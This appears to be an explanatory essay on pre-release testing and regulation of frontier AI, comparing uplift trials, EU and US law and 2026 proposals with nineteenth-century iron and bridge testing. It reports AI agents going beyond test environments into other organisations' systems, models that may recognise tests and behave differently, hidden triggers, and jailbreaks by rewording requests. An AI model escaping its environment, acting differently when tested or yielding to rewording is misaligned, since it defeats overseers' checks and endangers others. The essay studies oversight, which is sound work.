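Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each describes capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company should have in place once a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar documents.

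These frameworks linked test results to decisions, which the GPT-4 tests had not done. But the companies had written the frameworks themselves and could change them. OpenAI said in its April 2025 revision that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Bauschinger had complained that only sellers had written the German cement rules of 1876, and the same complaint applies to these frameworks.

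### From a risk to a result

A pre-release evaluation starts with choosing a risk. One risk in Anthropic's policy was that a model might seriously help someone with only basic technical training make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so an evaluator has to measure something that would come earlier. Anthropic ran several such tests before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One, described in the model's system card, measured how well people could plan.

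Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. A control group had only the internet. Other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the model could do rather than what it would normally refuse. Graders then scored each plan against a list of key steps.

The control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Evaluators call the ratio between the two the uplift:

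uplift = 63 ÷ 25 = 2.5

A group using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42 per cent, an uplift of 1.7.

The groups were small, and the card gives a margin of 13 points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If the errors ran in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). The measure also has a ceiling, since even a perfect plan gives an uplift of only four when the control group scores 25 per cent.

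The evaluator then compares the result with the pass mark. Anthropic's policy put the burden on the company to rule out the dangerous capability, and after this and other tests, Anthropic decided it could not. It released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter protections, including tighter security around the model's files and filters on dangerous questions. It said it had not established that the model needed them. It reported the scores and its reasoning in the system card.

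So this evaluation had a test, a pass mark and a consequence, and a buyer of iron would have recognised the order of the steps. The difference is that in Kirkaldy's trade the client set the pass mark and Kirkaldy broke the sample. Here the company selling the model chose the risk, designed the trial, set the standard and decided what to do about the result. (Whether a planning exercise says much about real attacks is a separate dispute.)

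### The European duties

The European Union was the first to make testing a legal duty backed by fines. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers worked out most of those rules after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became popular at the end of 2022. Its popularity prompted the rules, much as cheap steel had prompted the Board of Trade's new stress limit in 1877.

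The strictest duties fall on general-purpose models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so it falls under the European rule.

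The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but developers do not need its approval before release.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Act lets the Commission enforce them only from 2 August 2026, so for the first year the Commission could not fine developers. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

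The Act makes testing compulsory in Europe and backs it with penalties, but it does not specify what test result would keep a model off the market. A code of practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Developers who sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators in most cases, but they decide for themselves what levels of risk to accept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

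### California's second attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was stronger than the law the state eventually adopted. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down and, from 2026, yearly outside audits.

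Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill using size and cost to decide which models it covered, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and, for each new frontier model, release a report summarising their risk assessments and any role for outside evaluators. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

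SB 53 dropped the audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company can comply without having an outsider test its model, as long as it says so publicly. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

### Access without a veto

Around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It lets companies submit a model for federal cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. By August, five Democratic senators were criticizing these reviews. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark Warner, calls the standards for judging a model's national security risk opaque and the government's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazard. On the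 senators' account, a company could not tell in advance what would count as a fail.

Members of Congress proposed several ways to go further. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft in the House days after the order, ArcaMax reports. Under it, developers would publish safety reports before releasing frontier models, and private auditors licensed by CAISI would check them. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the penalty as $1 million per violation and notes that industry objected to the audits. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) tries to define acceptable risk mitigation by reference to a model's anticipated benefits, a standard that an auditor would find much harder to apply than a limit of five tons per square inch.

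In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act. He compared testing AI before release with safety standards for drugs and cars, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at least 21 days before release. Developers that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

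The bill resembles Britain's railway law of 1840 more than the law of 1842. King & Spalding explain that the NSA could offer guidance on the weaknesses it found, but the developer would not have to fix them or wait for approval. But the bill avoids one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, because it defines a frontier model by what the model can do, not by a fixed amount of computing.

By September, Senate negotiators were considering giving the government the power to block unsafe AI models. The draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

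Warner tried a different approach that same day, asking the Senate to pass a new bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. This procedure fails if a single senator objects, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to write enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports these terms and Cruz's reasons. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, wanted a role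 for independent judges, and said a federal standard had to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

| Measure in 2026 | Access before release | Power over the developer | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees | None | In use |
| House draft, June | Published safety report | Licensed auditors, fines | Draft |
| Warner's July bill | At least 21 days | Fines for withholding access | Introduced |
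| Senate draft, September | Under negotiation | Could block a release | Talks stalled in September |
| Warner's September bill | At least 45 days | Enforceable standards | Blocked on 29 September |

The objections came from both parties. Roll Call notes that the Republican Josh Hawley also called for mandatory testing before release. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said the Senate should return to Washington if a catastrophic AI event happened before the November election. The Armagh rail disaster had pushed legislators to adopt a remedy that was already available. In September 2026, the senators had several possible remedies and had not agreed on one.

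### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had gone beyond their test environments, sometimes into other organisations' systems. On 16 September, more than a dozen advocacy groups cited the incidents in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), one of the signers. The groups asked for binding standards and compulsory, independent audits.

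On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an order issued that day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

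*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and that stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

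The outside auditor's job under this text is to assess the company's controls, which is useful but does not test the model directly. A review of Bouch's inspection arrangements at the Tay Bridge might have shown that nobody was watching the foundry, but not how weak the lugs were.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. A delayed release is a serious consequence, but OpenAI alone decided on it.

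A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of the follow-up. Its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December it met the six companies, with SpaceX replacing xAI. They agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, with minimum internal standards for those controls due by 31 January 2027.

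The commitment on board oversight is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

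Another voluntary text, a set of ten principles for responsible development, appeared the next day. Its signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, and it grew out of a meeting with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### The five intervals so far

Of the five intervals used for the bridges, some are still open for AI and two have happened in the wrong order.

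| Interval | Frontier AI, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First use to failure | Four years since ChatGPT without a mass-casualty accident; about three and a half years to the summer's incidents |
| Failure to report | Companies disclosed most of the incidents themselves |
| Report to agreed limit | No common pass mark |
| Limit to binding rule | EU and Californian rules came before any agreed limit |
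| Rule to compliance | One year from the EU's duties to its power to fine, and two years for older models |

As with bridges, how long the response took depends on the starting point. The first European duties came about two years and five months after the release of GPT-4, and the power to fine came a year later. The accord looks much faster. Warner was citing one of the incidents by 23 July, and the companies signed 68 days later. The Regulation of Railways Act came 79 days after Armagh, but it was a law, while the accord is a promise.

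The incidents were probably not the only reason for the accord. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a report of 1 July that the White House was already in advanced talks with the companies about voluntary arrangements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces that idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and says the discussions began before September's alarm about safety. The accord's wording about models that enter systems in unintended ways closely matches the incidents, so the incidents may have influenced what the accord says more than the decision to have one.

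There has been no mass-casualty AI accident, so the whole testing regime has formed without one. Outside tests, government institutes, company frameworks, the European duties, California's law and Executive Order 14409 came before the summer's disclosures. The accord, its deadlines and Warner's September bill came after them.

Most of these parts are voluntary. No US federal law requires developers to submit frontier models for testing, and the institutes depend on the companies' consent. Only the European duties and the state laws are compulsory, and Congress may override the state laws. The House draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the Senate draft would also override them. If Congress did this without requiring testing itself, American developers would have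 fewer binding duties than they had at the start of 2026.

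## Whether the bridge precedent carries over to AI

An engineer who tests steel can look up the shape of the sample, the procedure and the pass mark. By December 2026, evaluators of frontier AI had the support of some binding law but still had no common pass mark. They may be at an earlier stage than the engineers, or a model may be too unlike iron for the same methods to work.

### Testing before the accident

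AI evaluation is a young field. Musschenbroek built his tensile machine in 1729, 155 years before Bauschinger's first conference tried to get testers to agree on methods. Aviation standards developed faster. The pioneers only wanted aeroplanes to fly reliably, companies and governments worked out basic standards between about 1920 and 1950, and the safety rules began to have statistical support after about 1960.

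Evaluators of AI have some of the same problems as Bauschinger's delegates. In 2023 Anthropic found that changing the labels on multiple-choice answers from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could move a model's score by about 5 percentage points. If the field is just young, the remedy is research into which details of a test change its result and how well a score predicts what a model does later, but time alone does not produce a good test. Iron testers made progress because iron behaves regularly, and researchers disagree about whether models do.

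The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* argues that people used to find and fix the dangers of some technologies after the harm was done, but began during the twentieth century to demand more care beforehand. Early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost hands to radiation damage. The first cars had no seat belts. Engineers later tested self-driving cars far more thoroughly than anyone had tested the first cars, and the essay treats the testing of chatbots as part of the same shift. It favours technological progress, and also argues that concern for safety has gone too far in places, for example by stunting nuclear power.

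One difficulty is that people test beforehand mostly for harms they have already seen. The United States made drug companies get approval before selling a new medicine only after a preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. After the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961, it began to require evidence that drugs worked. Testers of a self-driving car know what a crash is, but nobody has a complete list of what a new AI model might do wrong.

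Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that industries often accept rigorous outside checks only after a disaster, and they cite the drug laws as examples. They want AI companies to accept such checks before one happens. Under their proposal, independent auditors would get secure access to a company's confidential information, verify its safety claims, and examine its practices as well as its models. American aviation was a partial exception to the pattern, since its leaders wanted federal rules, but standards still rose sharply after later accidents such as the 1956 Grand Canyon crash.

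There is some evidence that outside testing helps. British and American government testers have found problems that developers then fixed before release. But at the end of 2025 most evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and the best existing work reaches only the lowest. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

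Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, and these organisations would gain from more demand for audits. The paper discusses this conflict of interest and cites the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Kirkaldy also lived on fees, but he had many clients to choose from, whereas an AI auditor has only a handful.

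Audits can also become a formality. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They conclude that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. The Tay Bridge, for example, passed its official inspection before it collapsed. But all of these cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid one.

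### A steel coupon and a model

A coupon is a small piece that a tester cuts from a plate or bar. These are its main differences from an AI model:

| | Steel coupon | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | Gives nearly the same strength | Can give a different score if the wording changes |
| Loads in use | Engineers can list most of them | Users keep inventing new ones |
| Testing to destruction | Uses up the sample | Leaves the model as it was |
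| After the test | Changes slowly, through rust or fatigue | Can change within days |

Two of Wöhler's samples of the same axle iron broke at 21.1 and 21.5 tons per square inch, a difference of 2 per cent. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models were similarly consistent. They took 160 dangerous requests from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), formatted each in 20 ways without changing its meaning, and gave them to 11 models whose weights anyone can download. A model passed if it refused to help. Another model judged the 35,200 answers.

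For most of the models, the best form of the test gave a score at least 5 percentage points higher than the worst, and for Mixtral 8x7B the gap was 20 points. In a set of 160 requests, 5 points is 8 requests and 20 points is 32. For the typical model, about a quarter of the pairs of wordings compared gave scores that differed by more than chance would explain. None of these was a frontier model, so frontier models may have smaller or larger gaps.

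AI test results vary with the wording of the test, but elongation figures for the same steel varied much more until Bauschinger's conferences set a rule for the marks testers measured between. AI evaluators could similarly agree on one wording, or on an average over many wordings.

That would make scores comparable, but a comparable score can still be a poor guide to safety. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep rewording the request until one version works. If each new wording had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is

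1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

The model that refuses 99 per cent of the time in the test would then help a persistent attacker more often than not.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude more broadly that no theory connects a model's score with its behaviour in use. They contrast this with crash tests, where engineers understand how speed and construction affect the result, so a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour should withstand one at any lower speed. Nobody knows which features of a request determine a model's answer, so a model that passes on one request may still fail on the next. They think it is scientifically impossible to assure a model's safety before release until researchers understand much better how models work inside.

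Engineers have managed without a full theory before, so "impossible" is too strong. Wöhler could not explain fatigue, but designers still used his tables. He had found that higher stress shortened a bar's life along a smooth curve, so designers could estimate the effect of stresses he had not tried. Changing capital letters to lowercase can turn an AI model's refusal into compliance, and no one has found a similar pattern that predicts when this will happen. Researchers would need patterns like Wöhler's to make testing useful, but not a complete theory of AI models.

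A buyer of steel needs to know the least it will bear, whereas someone testing a model for a dangerous skill often needs to know the most it can do. A low score may only mean that the tester prompted the model poorly. In December 2023, Google announced a record score for its Gemini Ultra model on a well-known exam benchmark, using a new way of combining the model's answers. Within days, Microsoft researchers narrowly beat that score with the older GPT-4 by improving the prompts. A company that had tested GPT-4 only with ordinary prompts would therefore have underestimated what it could do.

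### How much testing would be enough

Dalrymple and colleagues give unreliable figures for bridge failures, but their argument about testing is better. Testers can show that a fault exists, but if they find none, they still do not know how likely one is. Users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Someone could even give a model a hidden trigger that testers would have almost no chance of finding.

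They accept that long testing can support a figure if the conditions of use stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is slightly generous. A car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first million without a failure. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, it has to go about three times as far. In general,

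trials without a failure = 3 ÷ highest acceptable failure rate

Demonstrating reliability by testing alone soon becomes impractical for physical machines. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that in aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. One aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years to demonstrate this. AI is easier to test this way because many copies of a model can answer questions at once, so three million trials is realistic.

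Making the trials resemble real use is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make an old test misleading. Some users of a model try to defeat its safeguards. A model, unlike a bar of iron, may also recognise a test and behave differently.

Levy and Perl would deal with part of this problem by making the conditions explicit. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. A tester would then feed the system random variations within that range and calculate an upper limit on how often it fails, without needing to see inside the system. Levy and Perl demonstrate the procedure on an automatic braking system. Perl also worked on Stanovsky's paper, so he evidently thinks some useful testing is possible without a theory of how the models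 work.

The method covers accidental errors but not deliberate attacks. It also assumes that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve, an assumption that does not always hold for language models. Researchers have compared its estimates with exact answers only for small networks, such as one with 300 artificial neurons. Those estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact answers, but for a frontier model there is no exact answer to check against.

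### Loads nobody has listed

After 1881 a British bridge designer could look up the wind pressure to allow for. Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in safety-critical systems, argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that the developer of a general-purpose model has no equivalent. They explain that American aviation regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because the dangers of software depend on where it runs. Such a developer usually does not know where customers will use the model, or what other equipment might catch its mistakes.

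They say that no accident in modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements, and that the fault has been in the requirements themselves. Before the 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Some large bridge failures of the twentieth century were similar. The steel at Quebec was good and the deck at Tacoma Narrows could bear a steady wind, but in each case the designers had overlooked another way the structure could fail. Making today's AI tests more precise would not prevent this sort of failure.

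As trains got heavier, nineteenth-century bridges also had to carry loads that their designers had not planned for, and a railway could respond by limiting weight or speed. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend restricting a system to conditions that engineers understand and adding a separate, simpler guard that they can check thoroughly. Stanovsky and colleagues would have regulators sort uses by risk and require human oversight of every high-risk one, whatever the model scored in tests. Both suggestions suit a program that reads medical scans but are harder to apply to a chatbot, which is useful largely because people can ask it anything.

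### Identical copies that keep changing

A steel buyer has to assume that the metal in the bridge resembles the metal in the test, and sampling could easily have missed a few bad links at Hammersmith. With an AI model, the tester can attack one copy as hard as possible and know that every identical copy has the same weaknesses. This also makes a missed flaw in a popular model more dangerous than a bad link in one bridge, because the flaw reaches all the model's users at once.

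The tester's advantage lasts only as long as the model stays the same. Companies change their models, the software around the models changes, and people find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and companies often update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to the new version.

If an audit takes six weeks from a model's release and the company replaces the model after eight, the findings describe the current model for only two weeks in every eight. Iron also changes in use, but slowly enough for an annual boiler test to be worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep audits with automatic monitoring, and treating a finding as expired once its assumptions no longer hold.

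### Investigating an AI failure

After the Tay Bridge fell, Henry Law collected lugs from the ruins and Kirkaldy tested them until they broke. The evidence of an AI failure is digital, and includes the exact version of the model, the user's request, the model's output, and records of any other software the model operated.

If all of this survives, investigators are in some ways better placed than Law was. Parts of the Dee girder were lost in the river, and nobody could have loaded the broken pieces again. Investigators of an AI failure can give the same model the same request a thousand times and count how often it fails. They can also change one detail at a time to see which one matters, as Kirkaldy did with pieces of a single bar.

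But the evidence may be lost, because a company can delete records to save money or protect users' privacy, and the outside software or website the model was using may have changed by the next day. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a rare failure may not recur when investigators look for it. If they find a phrase that reliably triggers the failure, they can reproduce it without knowing what inside the model caused it. Kirkaldy similarly showed that a sudden break could make iron look crystalline long before anyone could explain fractures in terms of atoms.

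Access is a larger obstacle than the technology. Henry Law worked for an official inquiry, and David Kirkaldy had no stake in the bridge. Most outside evaluators of AI can only send requests to a finished product, as any customer can. Once a company has withdrawn the version that failed, they cannot test it. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but a company's report is a poor substitute for access to the model and its records.

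*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that looks to other industries for a better system. In aviation and nuclear power, operators report accidents and near misses, and investigators study them so that others can avoid the same faults. According to Brundage and colleagues, such reporting works only if it is independent and the people who report problems are protected from retaliation.

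Near misses are especially valuable for frontier AI, because there has been no mass-casualty accident to study. Investigators would want to examine the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents went beyond their test environments, but companies chose what to disclose about most of them. Public collections of incidents contain less detail than those disclosures. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that every serious incident involving frontier AI fitted into four broad categories, such as deliberate misuse or unintended behaviour. Such a collection is more like Vose's list of fallen bridges than Kirkaldy's study of fractures, because it shows what kinds of failure happen but usually not how they happen.

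### Why AI could be faster or slower than iron

Frontier AI testing already has the kind of institutions that iron testers had to build. Britain and the United States set up government testers shortly after the first frontier chatbots appeared, while the Prussian state opened its public laboratory decades after railways began using iron axles. Only a few companies build frontier models, which could make it easier for a regulator to oversee them or, as with the railways, easier for them to resist a rule.

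The tests are also quicker than Wöhler's experiments, which took twelve years. Levy and Perl report that their statistical method took less than 16 minutes on small networks, where an exact calculation took hours. Evaluators cannot speed up trials with human participants in the same way, but they can rerun most other tests whenever a model changes.

Agreeing on pass marks could take much longer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that rules based on benchmark scores are unreliable if the benchmarks are saturated, contaminated or strategically designed. A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model scores too well for it to tell them apart, contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, and strategically designed when its questions are chosen to favour a particular result. If a steel sample does not break, the tester can add more weight and stay on the same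 scale, but if every model passes an AI test, evaluators have to write a harder one, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

Even a perfect measurement would not settle where to set the pass mark. Levy and Perl say that no major AI law or framework states a numerical acceptable failure rate, and they rightly treat setting one as a decision for a public authority. The choice was fairly easy for a railway bridge, since nobody wanted one to fall and extra iron cost a known amount. A general-purpose model may help thousands of people find flaws in their own software while also helping a criminal find them in someone else's, so people who agree on the test results can still disagree about whether to release it.

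Companies may also lower their standards to keep up with rivals. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that such races happen within particular industries and that regulators can deal with them there. Its best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. The essay argues that safety contributed to Waymo's success and that the threat of losing a licence kept companies careful.

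This evidence comes from a few companies that also differed in other ways, but the mechanism is believable. It depends on people being able to trace harm to a product. The essay contrasts cars with social media, where researchers still disagree about the harm and companies had less reason to be careful. It is clear which car was involved in a crash, but it is often hard to prove that a chatbot contributed to a fraud or a suicide, so general-purpose AI is probably closer to social media in this respect. Developers of frontier models in the United States also have no licence that could be revoked.

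### Harm that cannot be undone

Bridge engineers learned from failures that did limited damage. The Dee bridge collapse killed five people, and within weeks railways across Britain were propping up similar girders with timber. Trial and error works much less well if the first serious failure does irreversible damage. If a company publishes a model's weights, for example, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall the copies if a dangerous flaw appears later.

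*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents an economic model of this problem. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster but may eventually prove disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

In their worked example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, and if it is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck. The damage in a sector would be between one and five times what the new technology produces there. It is best for a sector to switch once its possible damage is below a threshold, which with their figures is

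threshold = 1 + (0.04 − g) × [(1 − r) ÷ (0.05 × p × s) − r ÷ 0.02]

Here g is the new technology's yearly growth rate and r is the old technology's output as a share of the new one's. The current belief that a disaster is coming is p, and s is the share of sectors that would be stuck. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. The formula gives this path for two growth rates:

| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
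|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. And when benefits far in the future are very large, a short delay at the start gives up relatively little of the total.

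Private companies would switch to the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this outcome by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors.

The result depends heavily on whether sectors can go back. If only one in twenty sectors were unable to, rather than one in two, the same formula gives about 15 years for every sector to switch at the lower growth rate, instead of about 43. The other inputs are also uncertain. The 20 per cent, for example, is simply double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk.

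The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this assumption, which is the one that fits bridges worst. Engineers found the weakness of long trussed girders because trains were crossing them, and would have learned little by waiting. If learning requires use, the best policy may be to start with uses where mistakes are reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest further work on a related idea, experimenting with the technology in a few sectors first.

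AI may spread slowly enough to allow such learning. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. It predicts that organisations will demand reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones, so obvious faults will appear early. But those figures are more than two years old, and success on a small scale can mislead. The trussed girder worked on shorter spans for about eight years, and people trusted the Dee Bridge because of that record.

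### Laws that come too early or ask too little

Brunel's fear that official rules would turn current errors into law came true on Britain's roads. In 1865 Parliament required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, with somebody walking at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. It set the speed limit at four miles an hour, or two in towns. Legislators were thinking of steam traction engines weighing 12 to 14 tons, which frightened horses and had already killed people.

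By the 1890s inventors were building motor cars of about a ton, but the law still treated them as traction engines. Parliament did not stop requiring a person to walk ahead of them until 1896, when it also raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour. The law clearly held back a kind of vehicle it was not written for, though critics' claim that it caused Britain's late start in car manufacturing is hard to prove.

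Early laws have also failed because they required too little. The American steamboat law of 1838 required inspections but did not define what counted as safe. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 set a more precise requirement, that labels be truthful, but in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it covered false statements about a medicine's contents and not about what the medicine could cure. A seller could still advertise a useless cancer cure if the label listed its ingredients correctly. The law also let companies sell new drugs without first showing that they were safe, which is why the sulfanilamide preparation could reach patients in 1937.

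California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, had vague requirements, left important details to a future board, and set a precise threshold that would soon have gone out of date. It covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In 2024, analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of training on this scale would fall from about $155 million that year to $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of decline, it would drop below $100 million in about 16 months, and the law would then no longer cover new models just over the computing threshold. SB 53 dropped the cost limit but kept the computing threshold. Early in 2025, Anthropic reportedly trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its most capable model, with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

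The steamboat law of 1852 had a better rule for boilers, although local inspectors enforced it unevenly. It set a specific pressure test that any sound boiler could pass, whatever its design. Legislators could write such a test because engineers already knew how pressure affected boilers. Nobody can yet write an equally good pass mark for a frontier model, and a law that tried would risk being as rigid as the red flag law or as vague as the steamboat law of 1838. A duty to keep a failed model's records and let outside investigators examine them would avoid this problem, because it can be specific before anyone agrees on a safe score.
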